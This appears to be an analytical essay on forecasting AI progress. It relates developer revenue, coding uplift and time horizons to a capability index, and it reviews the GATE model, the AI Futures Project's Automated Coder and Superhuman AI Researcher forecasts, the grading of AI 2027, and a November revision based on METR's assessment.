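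OpenAI's recent figures are harder to interpret. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) reported in late September that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July, but *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the annualized figure at $50 billion both at the end of September and two months later. The lower figure fits the quarter's $10 billion in revenue much better. $70 billion a year is $5.8 billion a month, so September alone would have brought in more than half of the quarter's revenue. The higher figure may include contracts that had not yet produced revenue. If $50 billion is right, OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat over two months in which the record ECI rose by 5 points.

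### What else moves revenue

A developer's revenue from its models can be split into three factors:

revenue = total compute × share of compute serving customers × revenue per unit of that compute

This equation does not include ECI. Better models raise revenue because customers will pay more for each unit of compute, and because investors who expect sales will fund more chips. All three factors can also change for reasons unrelated to capability.

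Suppose a company raises the share of its compute that serves customers from 40% to 80%, and its revenue doubles. Under the 15-point rule, that would imply a gain of 4.5 ECI points. The share can't double again, so a curve fitted while it was rising will overestimate later growth. The share could also fall, since a company close to an Automated Coder might well decide that its chips are worth more in its own research than in serving customers. Revenue would then flatten as the milestone approached, so anyone waiting for revenue to reach the threshold would recognize the milestone too late.

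Companies also use models before they sell them. Anthropic staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April. The Automated Coder milestone depends on the models a company has internally, while revenue depends on the models it sells, so a longer delay between internal use and sale would also make revenue lag behind the milestone.

Anthropic's third quarter suggests that a chip shortage was already affecting its business. The company spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it says costs significantly more than compute under its long-term contracts. Its operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and charitable donations, fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. If that capacity arrives faster than capability grows, revenue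 could temporarily rise above the curve relating it to capability. If chips remain scarce, revenue will fall below that curve unless customers bid up prices enough to compensate.

Prices have fallen recently. Anthropic estimates that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. With the same usage but no cuts or discounts, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%. Usage would probably have grown less at the old prices, so the true effect is smaller. Competition makes such cuts more likely, because the price a developer can charge depends largely on how much better its models are than the next best. If every company's models improve by 15 points, customers may get most of the benefit. That would bend the revenue curve downward, although the total value of AI to the economy might still grow as fast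 as before. A merger or a long lead for one company would have the opposite effect.

Many customers also don't need the model with the record score. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, a study using a benchmark of high-value professional work, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, and they expect AI's impact to become more uneven. If most revenue comes to depend on cheaper models, higher record scores will add less revenue.

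Revenue may also curve upward as ECI rises. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the organisation's standard for an employee. A model whose work always needs checking is worth only part of a salary. Once a model can do the whole job, its price can approach what the employer pays a person, so a small gain in ECI near that point could bring a large gain in revenue.

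Customers take time to adopt each new model. By September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, judging by the net revenue retention of about 900% that Rijo reports. Some of that increase presumably came from customers finding uses for abilities that models already had. While ECI rises steadily, a constant delay doesn't worsen the fit, because each revenue figure corresponds to a somewhat earlier score. The delay matters when the pace changes. On 9 November, Fable 5.2 raised the record ECI by 5 points. On the curve, that increase corresponds to the leader's revenue more than doubling, from $81 billion to about $175 billion, which nobody should expect within weeks. Revenue will fall further behind the curve if capability keeps accelerating, and will catch up if progress slows.

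Finally, the size of the world economy, about $100 trillion a year, limits revenue. Starting from $81 billion, revenue that followed the 15-point rule would reach that level after 46 points, or about three years at the recent pace, so the curve has to flatten before then unless AI makes the economy much larger. The table compares the exponential with an S-shaped curve that levels off at an invented ceiling of $10 trillion.

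| ECI points above the October 2026 level | Exponential curve | Curve with a $10 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $81 billion | $81 billion |
| 15 | $810 billion | $755 billion |
| 30 | $8.1 trillion | $4.5 trillion |
| 45 | $81 trillion | $8.9 trillion |

The two differ by only 7% after a tenfold rise, far too little to detect in such noisy data, so past revenue is almost no help in estimating the ceiling. This may not matter much for the Automated Coder if the threshold is below $1 trillion. But it would matter if the ceiling were lower. For example, if AI developers mainly sell to programmers, the leader's revenue might level off before it reached the threshold.

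### From effective compute to output: GATE

A forecaster can model how AI would produce economic output instead of fitting a curve to past revenue. The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) does this. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the economy into many labor tasks and models how investment funds compute, compute enables the automation of tasks, and automated tasks produce output. Part of that output is then reinvested.

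Effective compute enters the chain in two ways, through training models and through running them. Models trained with more effective compute can do a larger share of tasks, which economists call the extensive margin of automation. The rest of the compute runs the trained models as "digital workers" on the tasks they can do, and more of it means more digital workers per task, which is the intensive margin. Compute used while running a model can also extend the range of tasks it can do, as it does for reasoning models.

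Unlike the revenue curve, GATE counts both uses of compute. In GATE, a company that doubles its chips without improving its model can produce more, whereas the revenue curve predicts the same revenue for any number of chips if ECI stays the same.

The effect of automation on output depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In an extreme example, simpler than GATE itself, an economy needs every task in fixed proportions and has unlimited AI labor for the automated ones. If AI takes over half the tasks and the displaced workers all move to the other half, each remaining task has twice as many workers and output doubles. At 90% automation, output is ten times as high as before automation. But if the displaced workers leave the labor force, output doesn't rise, because the remaining tasks have no more workers than before. GATE lets users choose between these two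 assumptions about displaced workers and set how easily tasks substitute for each other.

The model then combines this mixture of human and AI labor with ordinary capital and a fixed resource such as land. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of consumption over time. Building up capital too quickly carries extra costs, and research gets harder as it advances.

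Epoch AI calibrated the AI side of GATE mostly from its earlier research on scaling laws, algorithmic progress, returns to research spending, and the physical limits of chips. The link from compute to automation has a weaker basis. GATE uses the same human-brain anchor as Cotra's 2020 report and assumes that enough compute can automate any task. Users can change the amount of compute needed for full automation. No economy has come close to full automation, so there is no data to check the upper part of the compute-to-automation mapping.

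Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an online summary, describes first results in which investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level of early 2025. In these results, even with modest returns to research, the economy accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Economic growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its historical rate of about 3% a year, or 6% to 60% a year, and it speeds up as the share of automated tasks rises.

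The most obvious objection to GATE is that it recommends far more investment than anyone makes. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. By comparison, Anthropic has committed $895 billion over up to two decades. The planner invests so much because it is assumed to know exactly how much compute will automate which tasks and to value all benefits to society, whoever receives them. Real investors don't know how much compute automation will require or how much of the gain they will capture. GATE has optional settings for uncertainty and for benefits that spill over to others, and both reduce early investment.

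Epoch AI acknowledges other simplifications in GATE. The model leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which makes its growth too slow. It also assumes that software can replace people in every task, which makes growth too fast because many tasks need robots or other equipment. Another limitation, described in the technical paper, is that GATE uses a fixed list of tasks and a simple rule for the order in which AI takes them over. In reality, new tasks appear, and a physical task may be hard to automate for reasons that more training compute does little to address. Epoch AI advises against treating the results as precise predictions.

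GATE is therefore poorly suited to predicting when a milestone will be reached, but it is relevant to the shape of the revenue curve. In its simulations, large investments come before most of the output, and growth is fastest when automation is nearly complete. If developers captured a constant share of that output, their revenue would rise more steeply with log effective compute in the late stages, and the ceiling on revenue would increase with the economy. An early flattening of revenue would then be weak evidence that no valuable work remained for AI to do.

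## Combining the three outcomes into one forecast

The AI Futures Project's model first projects how fast effective compute will grow. It then uses an outcome curve to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) would need, and finds the date when the projection reaches that amount. Nearly every input is uncertain, so the model repeats the calculation many times with different values. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of those values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

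### From inputs to a date

The calculation starts with projections of the leading company's computing power and human workforce. The model adds the work of AI agents to that of human programmers to get total coding labor. More coding labor lets the company set up experiments faster, but experiments also need chips, so the benefit shrinks if the supply of chips doesn't keep up. How much the company learns from its experiments depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and interpreting the results.

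Together these determine how fast algorithms improve, though each improvement takes more effort than the last. Better algorithms and more training compute raise effective compute. This makes AI better at both coding and research, which speeds up the next improvements.

A simplified forecast shows how much this feedback matters before AC. It uses Kokotajlo's inputs from August 2026: a coding uplift of 2 at an ECI of 161, uplift minus 1 doubling with every 6.25 ECI points, and AC at an uplift of 20. ECI starts out rising by 15 points a year, of which 6 come from more training compute and 9 from better methods. I.e. the split is roughly the one implied by 9.3 points per order of magnitude. Suppose also that algorithmic progress doubles in speed when coding uplift rises tenfold. (That last figure is invented.)

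| Coding uplift | ECI | Speed of algorithmic progress | ECI points a year | Months from August 2026 | Months without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 161 | 1x | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 167 | 1.1x | 16 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 174 | 1.3x | 18 | 9 | 10 |
| 9 | 180 | 1.6x | 20 | 13 | 15 |
| 17 | 186 | 1.9x | 23 | 17 | 20 |
| 20 | 188 | 2x | 24 | 17.5 | 21 |

Gaining the 27 ECI points still needed would take roughly 700 times the effective compute of August 2026. Feedback moves the forecast date from May 2028 to about the end of January 2028. The change is less than four months because most of the speed-up comes near the end, and because faster research doesn't speed up the growth that comes from buying chips.

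Feedback matters more after AC, when further gains in coding help less and research taste becomes the main source of acceleration. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and let β measure how quickly new improvements get harder to find. With a fixed supply of chips, each doubling of effective compute multiplies its growth rate by 2^(m − β). If β is 1, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before when m is 1.2, and 15% more when m is 0.8. Lifland's parameters in the original version of the model gave a 38% chance that m exceeds β.

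### The August forecasts

The model runs separately with the AC requirement set by time horizon, coding uplift and revenue. It then takes a weighted average of the three resulting probabilities, rather than of the dates, using weights that each author chooses. Suppose the weights are 50%, 25% and 25%, and the three methods give AC a 60%, 40% and 50% chance, respectively, of arriving by some date. The combined chance is then 52.5%.

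The authors give uplift the most weight because its level at AC is the easiest to guess. They also expect uplift minus 1 to stay closer to an exponential in log effective compute than time horizon does, so the forecast depends less on how sharply the curve bends.

For Kokotajlo, the three methods gave nearly the same date, and the combined median was about December 2027. The simple uplift formula gives May 2028 with his inputs, but it leaves out feedback and the faster growth in uplift that the full model projects close to AC.

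Each author then uses their judgement to adjust the model's output. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives these final forecasts for AC, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
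| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo made the smallest changes, moving the date one month earlier and narrowing the range slightly because the methods agreed. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered the chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

Lifland moved the forecast later to allow for errors in the model and for shortages of training data. The model assumes that training data will improve in step with algorithms. Experience with the project's earlier model supports the allowance for errors. That model put a similar milestone in December 2028, Lifland moved it to 2030 on instinct, and in August 2026 Lifland still thought the later date looked better.

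### What the agreement is worth

The AI Futures Project calls the agreement among the three methods somewhat encouraging. The agreement is some evidence that the thresholds are roughly consistent with one another. Kokotajlo had to guess what uplift, time horizon and revenue would correspond to the same milestone, and reports choosing them before working out the dates. If one guess had been wildly inconsistent with the others, its date would probably have been noticeably different.

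All three methods use the same projected path of effective compute, so they could agree even if that path is wrong. Suppose they put AC at 20, 25 and 30 ECI points above the August 2026 level. The table shows the resulting dates if ECI rises at the expected 15 points a year, and at slower and faster rates.

| ECI points a year | 20 points needed | 25 points needed | 30 points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
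| 10 | August 2028 | February 2029 | August 2029 |
| 15 | December 2027 | April 2028 | August 2028 |
| 20 | August 2027 | November 2027 | February 2028 |

At the slower pace, all three dates would be 8 to 12 months later. They would still be within a year of each other, so a forecaster who checked only whether they agree would not notice the error.

This applies to errors about future growth. An error about the present growth rate mostly cancels out, because the forecasters estimate how fast each outcome is changing per month and the model converts that into a change per ECI point. If ECI were rising by 12 points a year, each doubling of (uplift − 1) would correspond to 5 points instead of 6.25. AC would then be about 21 points away instead of 27, and reaching it at 12 points a year would still take 21 months.

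Shared errors also limit how much averaging helps. Suppose each method has a typical error of one year from its own data and threshold, and another year from the common path. A single method is then off by about 1.4 years (the square root of 2). Averaging three methods reduces this to about 1.2 years, whereas averaging three fully independent methods would reduce it to 0.8. Mixing similar forecasts leaves the range about as wide as before, so the project's mixture doesn't wrongly assume that the methods are independent. Kokotajlo goes a step further by becoming more confident, and a small increase in confidence seems reasonable.

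The same person also chooses the inputs for all three methods. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing but may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift inputs. The authors' medians are 26 months apart, so the forecast depends much more on who chooses the inputs and makes the final adjustments than on which of the three methods Kokotajlo chooses.

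Past revisions show how much the shared part of the model can move a forecast. When the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 timelines model in December 2025, its forecasts for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mainly because the new model changed how it treats AI's speedup of research. New data then moved the forecasts earlier. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's AC median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

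### Grading AI 2027

The project also checks its forecasts against *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The project compares each measurable prediction with what happened and expresses the result as a pace, where 100% means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario.

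Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what AI 2027 predicted. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, with more data and some old predictions removed, their estimate was 70% to 90%.

The individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario expected 85%. Time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in a central run of the project's April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace in the project's originally published graph, which contained an error.

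To turn a pace into a date, the authors stretch the 1.75 years between the scenario's publication and its automation of coding:

date = 2025.25 + 1.75 / pace

A pace of 75% gives mid-2027, and 60% gives early 2028. Kokotajlo found it interesting that these dates are close to the dates from the three outcome curves. The formula keeps the relative pace constant, although the scenario gets faster as AI takes over more research. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, so they moved the scenario's year of takeoff (from automated coding to superintelligence) to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, instead of between late 2027 and mid-2029.

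The grading is only a partly independent check, because it includes revenue, time horizon and uplift, the same three outcomes the model uses. It also combines largely unrelated measures. The August total included public attention to AI, where the scenario made its biggest error, but a lack of public attention doesn't slow AI down. One author later wrote that they perhaps should have left this measure out, which would have given an earlier date.

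In the February grading, uplift, the measure most relevant to AC, was only about 17% of the prediction, far below the average. Part of the shortfall arose because the authors had lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point. An overall pace of 65% could therefore be a fair summary of benchmarks, revenue and data centres but a poor measure of how much AI had sped up research.

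*AI 2027* also compares less favourably with real work inside AI companies, where time horizons are much shorter than on METR's tasks. Naam finds that at 80% success, the horizons in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 114 times as long as the one at Google.

### A simpler model

Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to 8. In the simpler model, the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100%, with no AC threshold. Its median forecast for reaching 99% is about 2032.

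Kwa mainly objected to the larger model's dependence on time horizon. Changing one parameter, which sets how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last, could move the forecast for AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa doubted that anyone could estimate this parameter well, and thought rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range much more.

One of the AI Futures authors disagreed in the comments, and also thought Kwa's model was implausibly confident that 99% automation would come before 2040. Kwa replied that if AI simply takes over a share of the work, the larger model's estimate of 1.6x uplift at the start of 2026 implies 37.5% automation. If the share was at most 20% a year earlier, uplift minus 1 rose from at most 0.25 to 0.6, an increase of at least 2.4-fold in a year. Such a steep rise would count against very late dates for 99% automation.

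Extending that 2.4-fold growth gives 99% automation in late 2031, close to the median of Kwa's full model. But the inputs were weak. The AI Futures author said the 1.6x was out of date and should have been 1.8x. With that correction alone, uplift minus 1 grew 3.2-fold and the date moves to early 2030. Both uplift figures also measured AI's effect as a multiple of the number of engineers. The larger model takes the square root of that multiple to get the equivalent speed-up, which turns 1.8x into only 1.3x.

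The two eventually agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better guide by the end of 2026, and in August the AI Futures Project made it the main method. Kwa's forecast of 2032 and Kokotajlo's of 2027 still differ, partly because they refer to different milestones. In Kwa's simplified terms, an uplift of 20 means 95% automation, which the 2.4-fold trend would reach nearly two years before 99%.

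### The November revision

In November, new evidence challenged the part of the forecast that the three methods share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data that outsiders rarely see, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had historically. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

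*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The figure fits if the 80% applies on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. By this measure, AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although most of the graded metrics had been behind it.

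The authors now focus on a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company with a SAR would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. All three authors expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A SAR can do all of a company's AI research, including the coding, so AC would have to arrive by then too. In August, two of the three authors had AC medians of 2029 or later.

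They produced the new dates in several ways.

| Method | Median or central date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of research speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
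| Exponential extrapolation of staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

These methods are again less independent than they look, because most of them rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own data. An error about one company could therefore affect nearly all of them.

The assessment is uncertain enough to allow such an error. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution is about 1.3-fold instead of 1.7-fold. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

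The forecast depends on how fast the speed-up grows as well as on its size. Requiring the simulations to also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the forecast later, because simulations that match only the November figure typically have AI's contribution growing faster than a rise from 1.2-fold to 1.7-fold in six months.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but worries that some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date substantially. Mowshowitz also thinks forecasters should have taken the companies' accounts of their internal progress seriously even without METR's report.

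The February 2027 date deserves particular caution because it comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model before the new evidence. They may match that evidence only because their extreme inputs compensate for a flaw elsewhere. Lifland and colleagues looked for such a flaw by considering different inputs and changes to the model, but reached no firm conclusion.
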